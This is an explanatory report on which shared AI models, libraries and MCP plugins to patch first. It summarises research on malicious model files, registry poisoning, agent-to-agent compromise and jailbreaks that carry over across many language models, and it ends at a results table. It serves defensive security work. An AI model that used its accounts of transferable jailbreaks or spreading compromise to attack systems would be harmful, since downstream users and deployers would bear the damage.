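# Which shared AI models and plugins to patch first

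## What is shared in an AI supply chain, and what does patching it mean?

An AI supply chain is the network of organisations behind an AI product, together with the datasets, models, software and services they pass to one another. Twenty years ago such chains hardly existed, because one team, often one researcher, collected the data, trained the model and tested it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen et al., 2025) traces how that work came to be split between organisations. Researchers began by sharing datasets and later shared trained models too. After 2022, general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini made it far cheaper for a business to adapt somebody else's model than to train its own.

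Sharing parts saves money, but a flaw in a shared part is in every product that contains it, and one exploit (a way for an attacker to use a flaw) may work against all of them. The people who can repair these parts have limited time, so they have to decide which to repair first. To decide sensibly, they need to know what the parts are and how each would be repaired, which is less obvious for AI than for ordinary software.

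### The parts of one product

A customer who asks an online retailer's support assistant about a late parcel may be typing into a chat window that another company built. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security, illustrates supply-chain risk with a retail site that embeds another company's chatbot through outside code.

The window runs on an agent framework, a software package that lets a language model work through a task in steps and call tools. The model began as a base model, a large pre-trained model that others call, adapt or build products on. The retailer or one of its vendors then trained it further on old support conversations, which made it a fine-tuned model. If the retailer runs the model on its own machines, it has downloaded a model file, which holds the weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves) and sometimes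 code. A serving library loads the file and answers requests. If the retailer instead rents the model over the internet, the provider keeps both the file and the serving library and can change them for every customer at once.

Some companies add a gateway, a single entry point to several model providers. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) warns that malicious code in a widely used gateway library ends up in the path of every request.

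The assistant needs a plugin to find the parcel. A plugin is a separately maintained piece of software that lets a model or agent use a tool or data source. Many plugins are now MCP servers, which follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, describes MCP as a simple, agreed messaging pattern and transport format. The last component is the connector to company data, which reads the order database, the returns policy and past tickets. A connector is often a plugin too, but this report names it separately because it gives access to the retailer's records.

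AI applications also borrow smaller components. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizers, which split text into units a model can process, and adapters, which are small files of extra weights that alter a model's behaviour without changing its base weights. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds training data and prompt templates. The retailer itself may add little more than instructions and branding.

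A dependency graph shows each component or product as a point, with an arrow from each component to whatever uses it. The component is upstream, and whatever uses it is downstream. Hopkins and colleagues draw such graphs only for models and datasets, but the graphs could also include serving libraries and plugins. The arrows leading forward from a component connect it to everything that depends on it. The component's reach is the part of that set that an exploit could compromise, measured either as a count of products or with each product weighted by the harm that would follow.

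Nobody knows the whole supply chain. Hopkins and colleagues observe that a company usually knows its direct suppliers, and sometimes its suppliers' suppliers, but seldom anything further back. Two components that look independent to the retailer may come from the same source three steps upstream.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, treats reliance on shared models as a problem for whole economies. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underpin applications in health care, finance, education and other fields, so a single vulnerability can cause failures in several sectors at once. Changing supplier may help less than expected, because models from separate developers can process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses. Repairing a model after release disrupts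 operations, and the measures available at that stage have limited effect. The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that there was little research on predicting or mitigating such single points of failure. The 2026 passage explains how these failures can spread but doesn't count the products that depend on any one model, so it establishes that the danger is real but doesn't help to rank components.

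### Four kinds of flaw

A patch removes a flaw from a component. A mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit, for example by filtering incoming messages or removing the assistant's permission to issue refunds. Which of the two is available depends largely on where the flaw is.

**Bugs in code** turn up in serving libraries, agent frameworks, gateways and plugins. Maintainers fix them by publishing a new release, which users then install. Ordinary software has long had systems for handling such bugs, including the CVE programme, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own identifier. AI software badly needs these systems too. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from agencies in eight countries that NCSC New Zealand published in March 2026, reports critical vulnerabilities in several major AI frameworks and libraries, some of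 which could let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. It also describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library and people who installed it got cryptocurrency-mining malware.

Some model file formats can carry executable code along with the weights, and that code may run as soon as someone loads the model. The fix is to replace the file with a clean one or, better, to use a format that holds only weights. The agencies say that safer formats rarely have significant downsides, so this is among the easiest fixes. It is also needed, since they cite 2025 research in which malicious model files got past the security checks of popular sharing platforms. A safer format keeps hostile code out of the file, but it doesn't remove hostile behaviour that someone has trained into the weights.

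**Unwanted behaviour in the weights.** A model's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so there is no single faulty line to correct. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) came out of a July 2022 workshop of security practitioners, machine-learning researchers, lawyers and officials. It explains that the word "patch" fits models badly because removing a vulnerability may require retraining, potentially at considerable expense, or may not be feasible at all. Retraining for security can also make the model worse at its ordinary work. Where many devices run locally fine-tuned versions of one central model, an attack or a mitigation that works on one version may fail on another.

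The workshop also ran into the more basic problem that people often disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Altering an image to defeat a face-recognition system is an attack, but few would say the same of wearing sunglasses, which may defeat it just as well. Unless people agree on what the flaw is, they can't agree that a fix has removed it. Musser and colleagues therefore expected developers and deployers to rely more on mitigation and to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online.

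The workshop took place before the boom in general-purpose chatbots, so its examples are dated, but its structural point has held up. Hopkins and colleagues compare ordinary modular parts to Lego bricks and AI components to a blended soup. Once a company has fine-tuned a base model, it cannot simply swap the old base for a corrected one. It has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new base and test the result. Two alternatives take less work. A developer can ship a small added patch, such as an adapter that steers the model away from the bad behaviour, or a deployer can put a filter around the model. The filter mitigates the flaw without removing it. Each added patch has to be tested to find out whether it removes the flaw or only covers it.

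**A protocol's design can itself be a risk.** In these cases the software works as its designers intended, but critics argue that the intended behavior is unsafe. The leading example, from April 2026, is MCP. Anthropic created the protocol in late 2024 and later gave it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, but remains responsible for the official libraries that developers use to build on it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports the security company OX Security's findings that these libraries start a plugin on the user's own machine without checking the command that launches it, and that every developer who builds on them inherits the exposure. By OX's own count, this affects more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers, though many downloaded copies will never end up in a working product.

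OX asked Anthropic for a change at the source, such as a list of permitted commands. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour expected, so the developers of each product had to add their own protection. The research led to at least ten CVEs rated high or critical. At the time of the article, LiteLLM and Bisheng had patches, while the coding tool Windsurf and four other products were still unpatched.

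*The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a bdtechtalks newsletter, reports that Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft all defended the design on grounds of flexibility. Its author objects that this leaves tens of thousands of developers, many with no security training, to write the same defence over and over. The project's maintainers argue in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* that a malicious local plugin can run any code because the user has started it, and that whoever deploys the plugin is responsible for isolating it. On that view, checking the launch command gains very little.

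The argument is sound for a plugin that is malicious from the start. It is much weaker when a legitimate product lets text from outsiders reach the launch command, as happened in several of OX's cases. One check in the official libraries could have made many separate repairs unnecessary in those cases. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that MCP's designers acknowledge in the specification that the protocol cannot itself enforce consent, privacy or tool safety, so the applications on either side of it must. A design flaw can therefore be fixed by changing the standard or by adding a guard to every product that uses it, and the people who would have to do the work disagree about which is reasonable.

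### Inheritance and contagion

A fix protects a product only once it is installed. Uptake, the share of downstream products that have installed the fix, can reverse a ranking based on how many products contain each flaw. For example, using invented figures, if 1,000 products contain a flawed serving library and a fifth of them install the fix, 200 are protected. If 400 products contain a flawed plugin that updates itself, and 90 per cent of them get the new version, 360 are protected.

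This arithmetic assumes that harm passes only from a component to the products that contain it. In this pattern, called inheritance, many products are exposed to the same exploit because they share a flawed part. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a demonstration in which a single malicious entry in a shared plugin registry spread to every downstream agent that installed community plugins automatically. Each agent got the bad plugin from the registry, not from another agent.

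In contagion, by contrast, a compromised product or agent compromises others, which need not share any component with it. For example, if the retailer's assistant exchanges messages with a courier company's agent, an attacker who controls the assistant could use it to take control of the courier's agent. That agent deals with dozens of other shops and could pass the compromise on to some of them. The compromise spreads through messages, shared documents and access rights, which a dependency graph does not show.

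Inheritance and contagion call for different calculations. Inherited exposure can be counted from a map of which products use the component. With invented numbers again, if 200 products contain a flawed library and the exploit works against half of them, 100 are open to compromise, however long the attack lasts. Contagion depends mostly on whether each victim produces, on average, more or less than one further victim, because below one an outbreak dies out by itself. If each compromised agent compromises two more, the first round adds two victims, the second four, and the seventh 128, until the attack begins to run out of susceptible targets. A component used in few products can therefore still deserve early attention if those products communicate with many others.

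### The decision, and who faces it

Someone has a limited amount of effort, in engineers' hours, testing and downtime, to fix flaws in several shared components. The fixes require different amounts of effort, sometimes vastly different, and the aim is to choose the set that prevents the most downstream harm for the effort available. Four kinds of actor face some version of this problem, with different powers and different ideas of whose harm counts.

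Only a component's maintainer, the person or company that looks after it, can patch it at the source. One change can help every user, but it can also break something for any of them. Hopkins and colleagues note that an upstream update may make downstream products fail or behave unexpectedly, and that the downstream company may have no way to undo it. Maintainers of related components also have to think about timing. When somebody reports a flaw in one official Model Context Protocol (MCP) library, its maintainers check whether the others have it too, so that all the fixes can come out together and no library is left exposed after another's announcement. Responsibility for changes to the MCP standard itself is more scattered, with different working groups handling process isolation, registries and server identity.

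A marketplace or registry, where developers publish plugins and models for others to install, usually cannot rewrite what it hosts. It can inspect, label, refuse and remove items. These measures take little effort per item and stop new installations, but they don't remove copies people have already installed. Registries could also screen submissions better, as Tom's Hardware reports that OX's researchers got a test package into nine of the 11 MCP registries they tried.

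A company that deploys AI, like the retailer, controls only its own products. It can install a patch, isolate a plugin, withdraw a permission, or switch the assistant off, and it will put its own customers and downtime first. Without a list of the components it runs, it cannot tell whether a newly announced flaw affects it. NCSC New Zealand and its partners advise companies to require and maintain such lists, with a software bill of materials for code and an AI bill of materials for models and their training data. They also advise companies to keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved, and want suppliers to report vulnerabilities when they discover them.

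A public coordinator takes reports from people who find flaws, brings in the affected suppliers and helps decide when to publish the details. It doesn't write patches, but it chooses which reports to pursue first, which suppliers to call and whom to warn before everyone else. It should take the widest view of harm of the four, since it answers to the public and has no product of its own to protect.

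Participants in the 2022 workshop thought that the existing processes for naming, scoring and disclosing vulnerabilities could cover many AI flaws with some adaptation. The NSA warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that AI agents, especially those that use MCP, bring risks that established defence strategies do not adequately address. These positions are compatible because a coordinator can have a good procedure for disclosing a flaw even if nobody knows how to remove it.

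The coordinator has the best reason to rank components by their total harm, but its more immediate problem is that much of the dependency graph is unknown. Musser and colleagues complained in 2023 that there was no standard way to track AI models and datasets along with their vulnerabilities, which made it hard to know how widespread vulnerable systems were. Three years later, Bengio and colleagues still find that developers and regulators have difficulty seeing all the applications a given model supports.

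## How many products does a flaw in one shared component reach?

With a complete dependency graph, anyone could count the products a flaw reaches by following the arrows from the flawed component. They would list everything its arrows lead to, do the same for each item on the list, and stop when a round adds nothing new. Each item goes on the list only once, however many routes lead to it, so a loop in the graph can't keep the search running forever. Hopkins and colleagues describe one such loop, in which a language model writes articles that later end up in the training data for its next version.

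In their directed-graph model, a component's parents feed directly into it, and its ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. Its descendants are everything it helps to make, directly or indirectly. A maintainer can find how far a flaw reaches by tracing the flawed component's descendants. A company that wants to know whether the flaw affects its products can follow the same graph backwards from each product to its ancestors.

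Counting descendants is only a start, because the count assumes that the exploit works in every product on the list and treats a clinic's records and a hobbyist's demo as equals. The remedy is to give each product two weights before adding up:

reach of component c = Σ q(c, p) × h(p), summed over every product p downstream of c

Here q(c, p) is the chance that an attacker can exploit the flaw in c in product p, and h(p) is the harm if they do. If every q and h is 1, the formula equals the plain count. q depends on whether the product loads the vulnerable part, whether its settings leave the flaw exploitable and, for flaws in a model's behaviour, whether the exploit still works on a fine-tuned version of the model.

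### Eight points, worked by hand

This example has four components and four products, and all its numbers are invented. The components are a base model, a model fine-tuned from it, a serving library and a plugin. The products, with the harm from losing control of each, are a shop's assistant (10 units), a staff search tool (2), a clinic's note-writer (50) and a coding helper (30).

All four products use the serving library. The search tool and the shop's assistant use the base model directly. The shop's assistant and the clinic's note-writer use the fine-tuned model, which is built from the base model. The shop's assistant and the coding helper use the plugin.

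Suppose the library's flaw is usable only under an unusual setting, so it has a 0.1 chance of being usable in each product. Its reach is then 0.1 × (10 + 2 + 50 + 30) = 9.2. The plugin's flaw has a 0.5 chance of being usable in the shop's assistant and a 0.8 chance in the coding helper, so its reach is 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 29.

A flaw in the base model has a 0.5 chance of being usable in the search tool, which adds 1 unit. It also has a 0.5 chance of surviving into the fine-tuned model and, if it does, a 0.4 chance of being usable in the clinic's note-writer. The overall chance for the note-writer is therefore 0.2, which adds 10 units. The flaw can reach the shop's assistant directly, with a chance of 0.5, or through the fine-tuned model, with a chance of 0.4. If the two routes are independent, the chance that neither works is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the chance that at least one works is 0.7,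 which adds 7 units. The total is 18 units.

| Flawed component | Products downstream | Weighted reach |
|---|---|---|
| Serving library | 4 | 9.2 |
| Base model | 3 | 18 |
| Plugin | 2 | 29 |

The weights reverse the order. Treating the two routes to the shop's assistant as independent is doubtful, since the same flaw travels both, but it matters little here. Depending on how the routes overlap, the chance that the flaw reaches the assistant is between 0.5 and 0.9 and the base model's total is between 16 and 20, so the base model stays in second place. The estimate for the library's setting matters far more. If the chance that a product uses that setting were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the library's reach would be 36.8 and it would come first. The arrows are enough to count products, but estimating the weights requires someone to inspect each product.

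For ordinary software packages, researchers can draw dependency graphs quite precisely. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) does this for the packages around language models, building a separate dependency tree for each vulnerable version to find which other packages depend on it directly and which depend on it through other packages. The version matters because a product that uses version 2 of a library is not affected by a bug that exists only in version 1. Models have no dependency records of comparable quality, so anyone tracing a model has to combine several incomplete sources.

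### What became of 16,977 flagged models

The most thorough attempt covers Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing models, which hosts more than two million. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) began with a database from Protect AI, a security company whose scan results Hugging Face shows to its users. By January 2026 the database listed 16,977 models with a reported problem. Some had files that could run hostile code when loaded. Others had hidden changes to their structure that altered the output for certain inputs, or unsafe operations that ran while the model was in use.

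Nguyen and colleagues then looked for these models in four places. They searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name and noted which of the matching repositories (project folders) also publish installable packages. On Hugging Face, they read the tags in which developers declare the base model they started from, and they searched Spaces, where people run small web applications.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | What those models reached |
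|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned children | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

For a maintainer or a registry, the small percentages are the most useful part of the table. The search found no public code that uses almost four in five of the flagged models, and more than 99 per cent have no declared children. The children that do exist are concentrated under a few parents. The four that the study highlights have 100, 50, 32 and 24 children, or 206 of the 419. Anyone who worked through all 16,977 models in alphabetical order would therefore spend most of their time on models with no known reuse.

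Of the flagged models, 3,765 have tags that list a base model, but only 57 of those have a base model that is also flagged. Most of these flaws therefore seem to come from the models' own files rather than their base models, although a gap in the scanner's coverage of the base models would produce the same pattern.

### One classifier, four routes

The study's main example is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a small model that sorts text by sentiment and has more than 655,000 downloads. The scanner had flagged its file as able to run arbitrary code when loaded.

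The first route is source code, where the model's name appears 594 times in 449 repositories. One belongs to Spark NLP, a language-processing library, and another to activepieces, a platform for automating office tasks, which uses the model in its Hugging Face plugin. The second route is container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) built from that code. Five repositories, including activepieces, publish production images that contain the model. The third route is through 82 Spaces, where the public can use applications based on the model.

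The fourth route is fine-tuning. Developers have made 24 child models from this model, and people have downloaded them 11,925 times, about half of all downloads of the 419 children in the study. Only four of the 24 moved to the safer, weights-only file format, and the rest kept the old one. Fine-tuning writes a new file, which may be clean even if the parent's file contains hostile code. But most of the children were never scanned, and several of those scanned triggered warnings, so Nguyen and colleagues conclude only that the flaw may have spread.

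The example also shows that fixing the original model would not be enough by itself. If its owner replaced the file, projects that fetch the latest copy would get the clean one, but container images already in use would keep the old file. The 20 child models in the old format would also remain unchanged until their 20 separate owners converted them.

### Mentions are not exposure

The flagged model that appears most often in public code is one Hugging Face made for automated tests. It appears 976 times in 350 repositories, mostly in scripts that test software before release, so replacing it would protect hardly any users. Ranking models by number of repositories instead of occurrences helps, because the sentiment classifier, which appears in 449 repositories, then ranks above the test model.

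A mention in working code doesn't prove exposure either, since the code may never load the model. To check this for part of their data, Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that weren't tests. That left 1,156 files in 817 of the original 5,040 repositories, or about a sixth. The excluded repositories are not all harmless. The filter removed code from the study's main example, the activepieces plugin, because it is written in TypeScript.

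In the most common frameworks among those files, the researchers identified 554 places where the code loads a flagged model in a way relevant to its flaw, and 553 of them met the conditions under which the flaw matters. The researchers had already selected these calls as relevant, and they read the code without running it, so the result does not mean that 99 per cent of all references to flagged models are dangerous. It does show that developers almost never protect themselves when they load these models. In 272 cases the loading function had no safeguard against hostile files, and in 261 a safeguard existed but the developer had omitted it or switched it off. The remaining 20 involved unsafe operations inside the model. None of the recurring code patterns included a check of where the model had come from or whether its file had changed.

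The study's most useful finding for choosing what to fix is that many projects built with different frameworks, including Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and Diffusers, call the same few functions to download and load models. Those functions reach far more projects than any one flagged model does. Turning on the safeguard by default in those functions would protect every project that had merely omitted it, whether or not a scanner has flagged the model the project loads. This would not help developers who turn the safeguard off on purpose, and functions that have no safeguard would first need one.

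The study's totals overstate reach by including mentions that never lead to a model being loaded, but they also miss any project that builds a model's name at runtime, keeps it in a configuration file or sits in a private repository. According to the study, the totals are probably too low. They also leave out most of the unwanted behaviour that training can put into the weights, because the scanner doesn't cover poisoned training data.

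### A map of companies

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps organisations instead of files. The researchers started with 36 large model providers and searched Google, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, for news of each provider's deals and partnerships. They then used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom. The dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations and other actors. Most of the analysis excludes rarely mentioned actors, leaving 4,520 actors and 37,472 links between them. Of the 50 extracted relationships the researchers checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

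They measured importance in several ways, and the winner depends on the measure:

- By number of ties, Google comes first with 1,345. It also leads on betweenness, which is high for an organisation that lies on many of the shortest paths between others.
- OpenAI leads on PageRank, which rewards links from organisations that are themselves well connected.
- NVIDIA has the most descendants within two steps, 1,817 against Google's 1,773. This measure comes closest to reach, because it follows the arrows forward.

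Another measure, SpringRank, ranks organisations from supplier to buyer. The chipmaker TSMC is at the top, while government bodies and companies such as Uber are near the bottom.

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues squared each company's share of the recorded relationships and added up the squares. One divided by that sum gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same result. The 1,204 companies with ties involving AI models are as concentrated as about 28 equal-sized companies would be, and the 740 in chips and computing are as concentrated as about 18. Across the whole network, the top tenth of companies account for 80 per cent of relationships. These are shares of reported dealings, not of sales, and the researchers expect revenue figures to show more concentration.

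To find chokepoints, they sorted the network into communities of organisations that deal mostly with one another, then counted each organisation's neighbours in other communities. Google has 574 such neighbours, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and NVIDIA 443. In the part of the network that covers models, OpenAI leads with 213. If one of these organisations failed, the effects would spread from one community to another.

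However, the search method largely determined these rankings. All 15 of the best-connected organisations were among the 36 names the search started from. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, as well as their reliance on English-language pages, a single search location and press releases that may flatter. As a sign of good coverage, they note that the figure of 28 equal companies is lower than the number of starting names. This is weak evidence, because a search for 36 companies' deals will tend to put those companies at the centre whatever the real market looks like. TSMC's place at the top of the ladder is more persuasive, because TSMC was not a starting name.

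Even a perfect map of companies would not give the reach of a flaw. One entry in the dataset records that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. It doesn't identify the model, the version or the applications, so a flaw in one OpenAI model might affect all of those clients or none of them. Nor can anyone safely follow arrows from company to company as they would from component to component. In the dataset, Scale AI prepares training data for Google, and Google sells cloud services to Meta. Bad training data would not travel to Meta over rented servers, although the path from Scale AI to Google to Meta looks like any other. (Meta has also bought data from Scale AI directly, but that is a different arrow.)

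Company links are more informative when a problem affects a whole supplier, for instance if an attacker takes over a provider's systems or its service goes down. They also help a public coordinator quickly work out which companies to call.

### Plugins that answer

Plugins on the internet can be studied more directly, by looking for the ones that are running. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) collected possible MCP server addresses from 11 sources in July 2026 and tested which of them responded as MCP servers. Padilla confirmed 296 of about 4,110 candidates in the last of four rounds, and 640 distinct servers over all four. Padilla tested 414 of the 640 for flaws and reported 68 vulnerabilities.

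The number of MCP servers found depends heavily on how one searches. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) began with 28,715 candidate addresses and found 7,973 live servers, over 12 times as many as Padilla found. Censys, a company that surveys the internet, found more than 21,000 in a May 2026 scan, and OX Security estimated up to 200,000. None of these numbers is safe to use as the total, and a ranking that depends on one of them is fragile.

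Scans do provide evidence for q, the chance that a flaw is usable, because a server that lets anyone in is easier to attack. In the larger study, 40.55 per cent of live servers required no authentication. Padilla's headline figure is that 91.8 per cent of tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access through a login. Padilla at one point calls this the rate of unauthenticated servers, but it includes servers protected by a key or a fixed token. In the one round that counted servers exposing tools without requiring any credential, 106 of 464 did so, or 23 per cent.

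The set of live servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6 per cent) no longer responded three days later. Some may have been down only temporarily, but a list of live servers becomes outdated within days. The servers that Padilla had rated critical dropped out less often, and only nine of the 41 were missing from the later scan.

A scan finds a server but not the products that call it, so an unused server counts the same as one behind a thousand assistants. It also misses every plugin that runs on a user's own machine. Padilla thinks these local plugins may be the majority, and OX's findings about unchecked launch commands apply to them.

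### What stays hidden, and what a list of ingredients can add

Private deployments are the largest gap. The GitHub search, the Hugging Face tags and the internet scans cover only what people have published or left exposed, so they miss, for example, a bank that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

Undeclared base models distort the ranking as well as the total. Suppose the developer of the fine-tuned model in the worked example never mentions its base model. The arrow between them is then missing from the records, so the clinic drops off the base model's list, the shop's assistant keeps only its direct route, and the base model's weighted reach falls from 18 to 6. The base model now ranks last, behind the serving library, although the real products have not changed. A missing arrow always lowers the apparent reach of whatever is upstream of it, so incomplete records make base models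 look less urgent than they are. A sensible check is to add back the arrows that probably exist and see whether the order changes.

Calls to hosted models leave no file for outsiders to find. The provider can count its direct customers, but some of those resell access. In Cen and colleagues' data, for example, ByteDance uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and OpenAI may not know which ByteDance products use them.

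The standard solution is the AI bill of materials, a machine-readable parts list that NCSC New Zealand and its partners advise companies to keep. If many companies shared theirs, a coordinator could search the lists for every product that contains a given component, which is the set used in the reach formula.

The existing lists contain little detail. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials from public model repositories and measured how complete they were. The bills always had the required structure but contained limited information specific to AI. Software can generate a valid bill automatically, but it can't fill in a base model or dataset that the developer never wrote down. A law that only required every model to have a bill of materials would therefore produce many valid but nearly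 useless files.

Nguyen and colleagues propose attaching vulnerability records to these lists, as developers of ordinary software already do with a format called VEX. A warning about one model could then pass automatically to its children, packages and applications. At present, a warning stays on the flagged model's page. The proposal would have alerted the owners of the 20 children that kept the old file format, provided each owner had declared the parent model.

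Even a complete and accurate list can only name a hosted model, and the provider may change what runs under that name. The list also doesn't show whether a product's settings leave a flaw exploitable, or what an attacker could do after getting in. The company that runs the product has to supply those two facts, and it has little reason to publish them, since an attacker could use them together to decide where to start.

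## Does one exploit work against many different models?

The reach formula includes q, the chance that an exploit works in a given product. For a bug in a serving library or an unsafe model file, an engineer can estimate q by checking versions and settings. For a weakness in the weights, q is harder to estimate because inspecting the weights file doesn't show how the model will respond to an attack. The engineer has to try the attack on each model or guess from how well it worked on others.

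The transfer rate is the share of other models on which an exploit made for one model also works. People usually use it to guess whether one exploit will work against many models, but two groups of models with the same average rate can need very different repairs.

### Five models and four attacks

Suppose researchers try four attacks on five models, A to E. The table shows two invented outcomes, one for a group of similar models and one for a mixed group.

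| Attack | Similar models it breaks | Mixed models it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B |
| 2 | A | B, C |
| 3 | A | C, D |
| 4 | A | D, E |

In both groups, 8 of the 20 attempts succeed, an average of 40 per cent. But attack 1 alone breaks all five similar models, while an attacker needs three attacks to break all the mixed ones. A fix that stopped attack 1 everywhere would protect four of the similar models, leaving only A exposed, but in the mixed group it would protect only A.

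Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that captures this difference. Systemic Adversarial Robustness, or SAR, is

SAR = k / M

where M is the number of models in the pool and k is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break at least a chosen share of them. A model counts as broken if any one of the attacks works on it. If no set of attacks reaches the chosen share, SAR is 1 by definition.

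Breaking the whole pool takes one attack for the similar models (k = 1) and three for the mixed ones (k = 3), so SAR is 0.2 and 0.6 respectively. If the attacker only needs to break four of the five models, attacks 1 and 3 are enough for the mixed group, and its SAR falls to 0.4. A lower SAR means that fewer attacks are needed to break the models.

SAR is calculated separately for each request that a model should refuse, or each image it should recognise, and then averaged. An average k of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the same three attacks work for every request. Nobody has the full table of possible attacks, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count only the attacks that their own search finds, and a better search might need fewer. Even with a perfect search at every step, their formula guarantees only that the count for a pool of eight is at most about three times the true minimum.

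### From handwritten digits to language models

The vision experiments used small models that recognise handwritten digits, grouped into three pools of 20. The models in the least diverse pool differed only in the random starting point of their training. The second pool also varied the training data and settings, and the most diverse pool varied the models' architecture as well. Breaking the most diverse pool took a larger number of distinct attacks, and it kept this advantage when the researchers allowed larger changes to the images.

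They then trained the diverse pool on labels from a single teacher model, a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The number of attacks needed to break 85 per cent of the pool fell substantially. Each model on its own was about as hard to break as before, so testing the models individually would have missed the change.

The language-model experiments used 100 harmful test requests and compared two pools of models before and after training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Opus 4.6. One pool had six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and the other had eight models from five providers.

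| Average attacks needed to break every model | Pool of six | Pool of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shared training | 3.26 | 5.41 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 3.07 | 4.07 |
| After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs | 1.73 | 3.82 |

Breaking half of the models in a pool took far fewer attacks. Multiplying the published SAR values by pool size gives about 1.2 attacks for the six-model pool and 2.0 for the eight-model pool, even before the shared training.

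These results show that a common teacher can make models' weaknesses more similar, but the size of the effect is uncertain. SAR also falls when each model becomes easier to break. In a third pool, of ten small models, SAR at 85 per cent coverage fell by 15.0 per cent while the models' individual robustness fell by 5.3 per cent, so part of the drop may come from lower individual robustness rather than shared weaknesses. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of a common teacher from that of extra training. Separating them would require a pool in which every model had a different teacher. The original six were also base models without safety training, so they are a poor guide to products whose models have learned to refuse requests.

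Patching a shared teacher model such as DeepSeek-R1 would not fix models that have already learned from its outputs.

### Alike compared with what?

Two papers describe different models failing together, but this does not by itself show that the models share a flaw. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents in financial markets, reports that two strong models from different companies fail more alike than two weak models from the same company.

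Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that such findings depend on how the analyst defines chance agreement. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64 per cent of questions and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent. Compared with that baseline, agreement on all 100 looks like strong evidence of a shared flaw. But if 80 of the questions are easy for every model and the other 20 are hard for every model, two unrelated models would also agree on all 100.

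Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in two large sets of test results, covering 72 and 451 models. Most of the unexplained agreement between models disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so a finding of "no monoculture" needs as much justification as a finding of monoculture.

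The choice of models matters too, because analysts estimate each question's difficulty from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the questions that those models all got wrong counted as hard, and the models seemed unrelated. The correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models, so a monoculture is hardest to detect when the sample contains only its members. In the set of 451 models, results clustered by developer and family in a way that subject skills didn't explain, and the researchers accept that some monoculture exists there. They leave open whether one exists in the set of 72.

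Their data are test questions, but the objection also applies to attacks. The claim that two models share a weakness means little without a baseline and a list of the other models in the comparison. Only the direct observation that one exploit works on both models goes into q, and it needs neither. The claim of a shared weakness matters when someone hopes to fix both models with one repair, since an attack may beat both because it beats almost every model. In that case there may be no common part to patch, and each owner has to do the work separately.

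### What a common base adds

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a common base matters. The researchers took base models from 75 pretraining runs (the long first stage of training), three for each of 25 datasets. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models. They then tried each of 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to answer a request it should refuse) 20 times on every model.

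| What two models have in common | Correlation of weak points | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data, in separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

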